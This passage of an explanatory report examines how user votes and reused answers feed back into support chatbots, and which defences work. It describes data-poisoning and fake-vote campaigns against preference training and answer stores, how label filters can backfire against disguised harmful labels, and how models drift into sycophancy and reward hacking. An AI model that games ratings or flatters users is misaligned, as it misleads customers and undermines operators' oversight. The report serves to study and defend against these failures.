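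The example makes several simplifications, and some of them matter a great deal:

- Users choose among a huge number of answers, so malicious users can always find the bad one. If they saw only two answers at a time, the same theory would let the good answer take over whenever fewer than half of the users were malicious.
- Malicious users choose the good answer a quarter of the time. If they always chose the bad one, even 5% of them would keep it at 7.5% of the output indefinitely.
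- Honest users can tell the answers apart. On BlenderBot 3, users were only about twice as likely to like a good message as a bad one.
- The model copies the users' choices perfectly, and neither the users' tastes nor the share of malicious users ever changes.

Wei and Zhang also looked for a general condition that separates safe cases from unsafe ones. It depends on the covariance of h and m, which is positive when malicious users tend to like the same answers as honest users and negative when they tend to like the opposite ones. From the rule above, it follows that

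new H − old H = (1 − φ) · Var(h)/H + φ · Cov(h, m)/M

The first term is never negative. If the covariance is positive or zero, the second term isn't negative either, so honest users like each version at least as much as the one before. If the covariance is negative, this guarantee no longer holds, but the attack may still fail. In the example, the covariance is negative throughout, yet the good answer wins even though 20% of users are malicious.

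The condition protects only honest users' satisfaction, which is a serious limitation for a chatbot that answers factual questions. Suppose customers cannot tell whether a certain router is a fire risk and like both answers equally. The covariance is then zero, and satisfaction never falls. But honest users' choices do not reduce the false answer's share, so malicious users, however few, will eventually make it dominant. If 5% of users are malicious and favour the false answer by 3 to 1, its share of the output rises from 50% to 90% in a little over 50 rounds. That would take more than four years with monthly training, but less than two weeks with a cycle as short as Cursor's.

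### Why real data is not enough

Original data stabilised the loops with honest users, but Wei and Zhang show that it only partly defends against malicious ones. This is because it pulls the model towards whatever the data contains, which may not be what honest users prefer.

Suppose half of the training data in each round comes from the chatbot's original output, in which good and bad answers were equally common. With 80% malicious users, the good answer settles at about 38% instead of disappearing. But with 30% malicious users, it settles at about 58% instead of 90%, because the original data keeps reintroducing the bad answer that honest users would have removed.

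In the experiments, simulated users ranked ten kinds of picture from planes, their favourite, down to trucks. Each round, the model produced 50,000 pictures and trained on the 25,000 selected. When the users' preferences were left unaltered, it drew more and more planes. The researchers then reversed a fifth of the preferences used for selection. When they chose which to reverse at random, the results varied from run to run, but in the run they show, the model still produced a fair number of the favourite kinds. When they chose the reversals for maximum effect, it ended up drawing mostly the kinds that users liked least. A test with 100 kinds of picture gave a similar result.

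Mixing in real pictures brought the proportions closer to those of the real collection, but it did not move the model towards what users preferred. Picture quality hardly declined during the attack, so an operator who checked only quality would have seen nothing wrong.

The attacker in these experiments had advantages that a rival of the internet provider might lack. It had learned honest users' tastes from its own customers, it could sample the target's output, and a fixed number of its reversals always succeeded. Nobody appears to have run the same test over many rounds with a language model and real votes.

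### How a repeated error comes to look confirmed

In an answer store, a mistake can spread without retraining. Each time the chatbot rewords the old answer about overheating and a customer likes the result, the new version can enter the store as a separate record. After a few months, a search for the orange light returns five records that agree, each with likes from different customers.

Agreement among five records is strong evidence only if the records are independent. When five independent sources, each right four times out of five, agree on one of two possible answers, the odds that they are right are more than 1,000 to 1. If four of the sources are instead copies of the first, the odds are only 4 to 1. The model is given only the text of the five records, which doesn't show that they all come from one wrong guess, so their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. A check for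 near-duplicates, such as the one in Chinthala's system, would miss any copy that was worded differently enough.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when generated answers keep entering the collection that a system searches. They used 200 questions from each of four sets, and five language models much older than current ones. After ten rounds, texts by people made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results. This is not very surprising, since by then the models had probably written about 50 texts for each question, enough to fill every place. But the search methods also favoured generated text from the start. When the collection held only five generated texts per question, one widely used method gave them more than 80% of the top five places on every question set.

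The share of correct answers hardly changed over the ten rounds, but wrong answers became harder to correct. At first, the top five results often included a correct text even when the model answered wrongly. By the tenth round, they almost always contained the right answer when the model answered correctly and almost never did when it answered wrongly. Fewer than 1% of the questions then switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. An operator who tracked only average accuracy would conclude that the system was stable and miss that the sources that could have corrected its errors were dropping out of the top results.

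*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) also found stable accuracy after adding 20 generated articles to ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. The articles made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. These articles combined information from the original pages and were right more often than those pages (67% against 52%). Generated text can therefore displace its sources from the top results without making answers worse, as long as it reports them accurately.

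*RAG Collapse*, by Druck and Smith (2026) of the marketing firm Graphite, comes closest to measuring what happens to an answer store over many rounds. Models answered questions from web pages, and some of the answers were turned into articles that the models could use as sources in the next round. In the most realistic version, the articles competed with the original pages in a search. With GPT-5.2, ten answers to the same question all named the same items for 7% of 742 comparison questions at the start and 74% at the end. Across all versions, which also included models from Google and Anthropic, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with essentially identical answers.

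When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first named some in every answer and others only occasionally. After five rounds, every answer named exactly the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half of the answers now appeared in all of them, while another who had appeared often was gone. Nine repetitions of the experiment produced different final lists, so chance played a large part in who stayed.

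A single article was often enough to start this, because the models cited their own work far more often than other sources. When one such article appeared alongside the original pages, the models cited it 38.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% for a page written by a human and 9.4% for a page probably written by another AI. This was partly because the articles answered the question more directly. But even among sources that a judge model gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%.

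An answer store could make the collapse faster and more frequent. Both happened in early tests when Druck and Smith reused the raw answers, as a store would. However, they added no new human writing during the simulations, used no votes and did not measure whether the answers were correct. They also left out factual questions, for which identical answers may be useful on a support line. For such questions the danger is that a wrong answer becomes the standard one, as it did in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

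### Real gains from selected answers

Repeated training on selected outputs can also make a model much more capable. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people publish a model's useful answers and developers later train on them. They point out that GPT-3.5's training data included web text that users had produced with GPT-3.

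The researchers simulated this with three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing rovers on Mars, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. In each round, the small model Qwen3 4B attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind. A program discarded every wrong solution and kept the shortest correct one for each puzzle. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions and those from earlier rounds.

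After five rounds, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% for the blocks and Sokoban and by 401% for the rovers. The model still failed most of the block puzzles, solving 154 out of 1,000, up from 52. But it had learned more than how to format its answers properly. At first it found block plans of up to about 20 steps, and later many of up to 35. The solutions to easy puzzles apparently helped it with harder ones.

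Selection was responsible for most of the gain. When the researchers trained the model on all its attempts at the block puzzles, both right and wrong, it solved only 79 after five rounds, even though the last round of training used 4,017 examples instead of 356. The model was tested on the same puzzles it practised on, as was the banking agent of Tablan and colleagues, but the only solutions it saw were those it had found itself.

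Corrêa and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on selected outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with a reward of 1 for each output that passes and 0 for the rest. In their experiment, the reward was easy to state because a solution passed only if it worked. When users select the outputs, their choices also act as a reward, but one that nobody has written down or checked. If developers train a chatbot to express doubt but users keep the answers that sound certain, the next round of training would partly undo the developers' work, even though no one at the company decided to reward overconfidence. Any bias in the selection could also accumulate from one version to the next.

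The researchers saw no sign of model collapse in runs of up to ten rounds, but they do not know whether selection prevents it or only delays it.

### Does this count as self-improvement?

The planning model improved by learning from its own solutions, but a separate program checked them and supplied new information in every round about which ones were right. Without that information, training on the model's own output helped only a little.

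Users can supply this kind of information when they know whether an answer worked, as programmers do after running code. In these cases, it is fair to call the loop "self-improvement", as long as users get part of the credit. For BlenderBot 3x, paid raters also deserved much of the credit.

When users cannot check an answer, the loop improves only the model's ability to please them. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem guarantees this improvement whether the explanation of the orange light that users prefer is true or false. Kongsilp's customer-service model learned mostly from failures that customers had thanked it for, so more rounds would only train it further to give polite replies that don't help.

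Even with perfect checking, a model learns most about what it can already do. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the training data fills up with easy examples, because the model rarely produces usable answers to hard questions. In the planning experiment, the number of solved puzzles rose quickly for three rounds and more slowly after that. A support chatbot would collect thousands of liked answers about forgotten passwords and very few about the rare faults its customers most need help with.

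## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The planning model improved because a program checked every solution. A support chatbot has no such program for most of its answers, so its operator has to rely on partial safeguards. The operator can limit who votes, count the votes more carefully, check what enters the store or the training data, and test each version before releasing it. Each of these has a drawback, usually that it takes time or discards some honest votes or good answers.

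### Who gets to vote

Twenty accounts can be enough to push a false answer into a store, so it helps to make accounts harder to get. In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. Each account needs a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimate that this costs an attacker about $3 a month per account, or $60 a month for twenty. Stricter checks would raise the price but also exclude honest people, and puzzles that prove a voter is human would slow everyone down.

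An internet provider can easily allow one vote per contract, but a free public chatbot would lose its anonymous voters if it required a login. A daily limit on votes per account stops a person from flooding the training data through one account, but it doesn't affect twenty accounts that cast one vote each.

Verification also can't stop real people from voting as someone asks them to. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a Community Note as unhelpful. The note had already earned "helpful" status but lost it after about a day. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

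An operator can also judge accounts by their past votes. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark called SafetyMix. They trained a small classifier, not a chatbot, to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. Honest users labelled everything correctly. In most tests, half of the users were trolls, and the standard troll reversed 80% of its labels.

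To find bad labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this until every message had a prediction. They then tried removing labels that differed from the predictions, removing users whose labels differed too often, and doing both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the researchers removed | Honest users only | Half trolls, reversing labels | Half trolls, marking disguised harmful text as safe |
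|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspect users and suspect examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All bad labels, using perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter achieved most of the possible improvement against trolls who reversed labels. Looking at a user's whole record helps because people who give one malicious label tend to give more. The filter did little harm when everyone was honest, but only 54% of the examples it removed in the reversed-label test were bad.

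All three filters backfired against trolls who submitted only harmful messages without obvious warning signs, such as swear words, and marked them all as safe. A filter of this kind can recognise a wrong label only if the rest of the data contains correct labels for similar messages. Nobody had labelled the disguised messages correctly, so the model that checked the labels had learned from the trolls' labels. Ju and colleagues think this contributed to the problem, as did the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels.

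The combined filter probably also did harm by removing good data. The honest users had supplied perhaps ten harmful messages in total, and a model that has learned to label harmful text as safe will reject some of their correct labels. About a third of the data the filter removed in this test was good. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing only suspect users discarded no good data and led to an even higher error rate.

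A rival's campaign against one router would look much like this. The false claim would be plausible, the rival's accounts would always approve it, and few honest customers would ask about that router. A filter that detects disagreement would have little to compare the claim with.

### Weighting voters by their record

An operator can give suspect voters less influence instead of excluding them. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) estimated how closely each rater's votes followed the quality of the notes, as judged from everyone's votes together, and weighted the votes accordingly. The least reliable 1% of raters had less than half the normal influence. With 20 to 160 ratings per note, the weighted method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here meant agreement with each method's own later scores, so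 the result shows that the scores settled sooner, not that they were right. In simulated attacks by coordinated groups, weighting reduced the squared change in targeted notes' scores by 8 to 39%.

Judging voters by their record risks penalising those who are right when most people are wrong. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated raters on the actual Community Notes software, which removes people who often disagree with the final decisions. This worked while bad raters were rare. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the final decisions enough that the software no longer recognised them as outliers. No helpful notes were published after that point, even though the bad raters had not coordinated.

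People may also change their votes to protect their record. In September 2022, Community Notes began tying contributors' privileges to whether their votes agreed with the outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,202 raters who were active before and after the change. The correlation between their votes and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters with minority views moved towards the majority, and controversial topics received fewer notes than other topics. The timing suggests the rule caused this, although other things on the platform may have changed too.

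Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to people whose votes are consistent after accounting for their usual views, even if they disagree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues warn that strongly partisan voters can be very consistent while ignoring quality. A support chatbot's operator can do better by scoring voters on answers that technicians have already checked. A customer who knows that an orange light means a line fault would then gain influence for rejecting the popular explanation that the device is overheating. But this works only for people who vote often, and most customers will rate an answer only once or twice a year.

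### Requiring agreement between opponents

The Wilson bound guards against a few lucky early likes, but it counts twenty likes from like-minded people as twenty separate opinions. Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The average level is μ, and i_u measures how generous rater u is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice mostly follows political orientation. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note's own score, i_n, captures what the other terms don't explain. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values.

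Suppose μ is 0.2, and two equally generous groups of raters (i_u = 0) have viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. A partisan note with f_n = 0.4 and i_n = 0.2 gets a predicted rating of 0.6 from the first group and 0.2 from the second. A nonpartisan note with f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.4 gets 0.6 from both. The first group's predicted rating is the same for both notes, but only the second note has a high score of its own (i_n).

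X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some further conditions, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. The penalty on large values works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero:

score = average · k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the average is their mean after subtracting the raters' generosity, the effect of viewpoint and μ. A note with an average of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an average of 0.6 needs 18. At BlenderBot 3's voting rate, 36 ratings would take about 800 views of the same answer.

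Because of this caution, X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte calculated that a third of the notes that met all the main conditions except the score would pass if they kept receiving ratings like those they already had, but many never get those further ratings. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished under realistic voting patterns, even when every rater was honest. Laprevotte's alternative rule could avoid some of this loss by publishing a note when its votes are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes already published. On past data, it added 35,945 notes, which randomly chosen raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had published.

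Organised voters can still defeat a bridging algorithm because it infers people's viewpoints from their votes. Selvam and colleagues considered an attacker who controls accounts with voting histories that place them on opposite sides. If these accounts all support the same note, the algorithm treats their votes as agreement between opponents. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold. The estimated cost of manipulating one note with ten accounts was $30.50.

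Those figures cover only the core of the algorithm, and X has other safeguards, such as looking for accounts that repeatedly vote together. Honest raters can also vote a note down once it is public. Because of the study, X added a check that calculates a second score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. An attacker can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked 1% of contributors, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, costing about $3,000. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in showing that the fix works, but the reasoning is sound.

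The random check would transfer to a chatbot more easily than the rest of the method. An internet provider could show stored answers to customers chosen at random and ask whether the advice worked. The bridging algorithm needs raters with long histories. Goyal and colleagues point out that it treats a newcomer as neutral, so it would treat nearly every voter on a support chatbot as an ideal judge. Questions about routers also don't divide people into lasting camps. Bridging would be more useful for a chatbot that answers political questions, where it could stop one side's favourite answers from winning just because that side has more voters, though it would not remove a mistake that both sides believe.

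### Training that resists bad votes

An operator who trains on votes can also change the training method so that a few bad votes do less damage. The strongest guarantee would come from a strategyproof method, under which no rater could ever get a model more to their own taste by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any such method can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would give them, which is 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem. In this setting, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

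They therefore propose a compromise, which estimates each rater's preferences from their comparisons and takes the median for each feature of the answers, such as length. Suppose five raters' preferences for longer answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, with the last one exaggerated. The average is 22, but the median is 3, and it would stay at 3 if the last rater reported a million. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. The model also approaches the best one as the number of raters grows, provided each still supplies enough data. The method therefore suits a panel of paid raters much better than customers who each give a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a rival with enough fake accounts could move the median.

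Other methods try to limit the effect of individual votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* studies DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, when an attacker can reverse up to K of the N preferences. In the simple models it analyses, the effect of a reversal depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the rater preferred. The operator can therefore calculate in advance which K pairs could do the most damage if reversed and leave them out, without knowing whether anyone has tampered with them. Even if there was no attack, leaving them out changes the average training step by at most 2K/N of its largest possible size, or 2% if K is 1% of the pairs. The discarded pairs may be among the most informative, because their answers differ the most. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

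Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each vote a reliability w between 0 and 1:

probability of the vote = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

Here p is the trained model's estimate of the probability that the vote matches the true preference. A vote with w = 1 counts normally, one with w = 0.5 has no effect, and one with w = 0 counts in reverse. The method lowers w for votes with a very low p. When the researchers reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, the trained model's results did not get worse as the share rose, and they were better than those of ordinary DPO trained on correct labels.

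It is hard to tell whether a single vote is honest, however. Suppose the model correctly predicts that people prefer one answer nine times out of ten. If honest and reversed votes are equally common, even the best possible test will misclassify 10% of votes. The method also depends on the model being roughly right at the start. If most customers believe the overheating story, the method may reverse the technician's vote.

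When nobody has tampered with the data, robust training can leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) compared it with ordinary training on correct labels, using a benchmark that averages performance on chat, safety and reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 with ordinary training and 61.96 with robust training, while a much smaller model improved from 61.2 to 62.6. The method guards against accidentally wrong labels, which is easier than guarding against someone who chooses which votes to falsify.

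### What gets into the store or the training data

The operator can automatically check answers against sources before reusing them, instead of relying on votes. This check would reject the overheating story if the manual explains the orange light. If the manual doesn't mention the light, the check either lets the story through or also blocks a correct explanation that technicians learned from experience. In Chinthala's tests, such checks more than doubled the response time and only partly prevented citations from getting worse.

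Experts can catch mistakes that customers and the manual don't reveal, but their time is expensive. Suppose the provider's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and customers like 2.26% of them, the rate on BlenderBot 3. If a technician needs five minutes to check an answer, reviewing all 2,260 liked answers takes 188 hours a month, more than a full-time job, while reviewing a random sample of 200 takes 17 hours.

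The technician can use the sample to estimate how common ordinary mistakes are and decide whether the admission rule is too loose. If 5% of the liked answers are wrong, the technician will find about ten and can estimate that the true rate is between 3% and 9%. But about 100 wrong answers remain among those nobody checked, and the sample has only a 9% chance of including any particular planted answer.

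Sampling is also weak against rare poisoned data. If 200 of 2,000 training examples are poisoned, as in Hilel and colleagues' test with an invented animal, a random sample of 200 will almost certainly contain some. If 250 of 100,000 are poisoned, a sample of the same size will miss them all about 61% of the time. Even an expert who sees a poisoned example may not recognise it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

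Votes are more useful for choosing which answers experts should read. On BlenderBot 3, a reviewer would have found bad messages about three times as fast among the disliked messages as among the unrated ones. But users disliked only a small share of the bad messages, so the operator would still need a random sample to find the kinds of mistake that users don't notice.

When experts make the final decision, fake likes can only get an answer into the review queue. A rival could try to waste the reviewers' time, but the operator can limit how many answers each account may nominate. The operator can also save time by admitting answers provisionally and reviewing each one only after it has appeared in, say, fifty prompts. Answers that the search rarely finds would then need no review, but up to fifty customers could see a false answer before anyone checked it. That risk is too high for medical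 or legal advice, so someone should check every such answer before it enters the store.

Reviewing answers one at a time does little to stop a chatbot from doing something too often, as when Composer asked too many clarifying questions. To catch such problems, the operator has to measure the chatbot's behaviour across many answers.

### Testing a new version and taking it back

Before releasing a new version, the operator can test it on a fixed set of questions whose correct answers come from technicians, so customers' votes cannot influence the results. The tests need to cover the failures that ratings encourage, such as sycophancy. For the support chatbot, some questions should include a customer's wrong explanation of a fault, and others should name each router. The operator can also count farewells, follow-up questions and different recommendations, since a sudden change in any of these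 can indicate reward hacking or lost variety.

If a chatbot makes no mistakes on 1,000 test questions, the operator can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 questions of the same kind. At 100,000 answers a month, that could still mean almost 300 wrong ones. A fixed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a team that keeps choosing the version with the highest score will gradually select for success on those particular questions. The team should therefore keep some questions secret from the people who do the training. It should also compare each new version with both the first version and the previous one, to catch slow drift.

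Releasing the new version to 5% of customers first limits the damage if the tests missed something. Instead of relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the operator should judge the version by whether its advice fixed the fault, how often customers had to contact the company again and what technicians found when they visited. Gradual release takes longer because the company has to wait for these results, and it has to run two versions in the meantime. It is also unlikely to expose an error that affects one customer in 10,000.

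Some mistakes will get through, so the operator needs to be able to undo them. This requires records of what each stored answer was based on and what data each version of the model was trained on. Keeping these records takes some storage and discipline, and logs that contain customers' conversations create privacy risks.

Expiry dates limit how long an undiscovered error can last, but only if rewriting an answer doesn't extend its date. Suppose stored answers expire after 90 days. If the chatbot rewrites the overheating story on day 89 and the new version gets its own 90 days, the error can outlast the original, and repeated rewrites can preserve it forever. A rewritten answer should keep the earliest expiry date among the stored answers it used, unless someone checks it again. Expiry also removes good answers, and those about rare faults may never collect enough votes to return. Checking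 old answers against the current manual before deleting them would save many of the good ones, but it takes more work.

The operator needs to keep an earlier version of the model ready to run so that it can roll back a faulty update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The operator also has to remove the withdrawn version's answers from the store and the next training set, or the fault may return.

The table gives a judgment of how much each defence helps against each kind of failure. "After discovery" means the defence limits the damage once someone has noticed the problem.

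| Defence | Honest error | Flattery | Reward hacking | Fake votes | Poisoned training | Accumulated error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts and vote limits | Little | Little | Little | Some | Some | Little | Fewer voters |
| Filtering or weighting voters by record | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some, but can backfire | Little | Loses good votes and dissenters |
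| Agreement between opponents | Some | Some, on divisive topics | Little | Some | Some | Little | Slow, and few answers pass |
| Random customers asked for a verdict | Some | Little | Little | Strong | Some | Some | Extra requests to customers |
| Training that resists bad votes | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some | Little | Some useful data, and accuracy in the worst case |
| Checks against sources | Strong where sources exist | Little | Little | Some | Some | Some | Slower, and blocks some correct answers |
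| Expert review of every candidate | Strong | Some | Little | Strong | Some | Some | A great deal of staff time |
| Expert review guided by votes, plus a random sample | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some | Moderate staff time, with most answers unchecked |
| Fixed release tests | Some | Strong if they measure it | Some | Little | Some | Strong if compared with the first version | Upkeep, and rare failures slip through |
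| Gradual release | Some | Some, if thumbs don't decide | Some | Little | Some | Little | Delay |
| Recorded origins, expiry dates and a way back | After discovery, or at expiry | After discovery | After discovery | After discovery, or at expiry | After discovery | Some | Storage, privacy risks and lost good answers |
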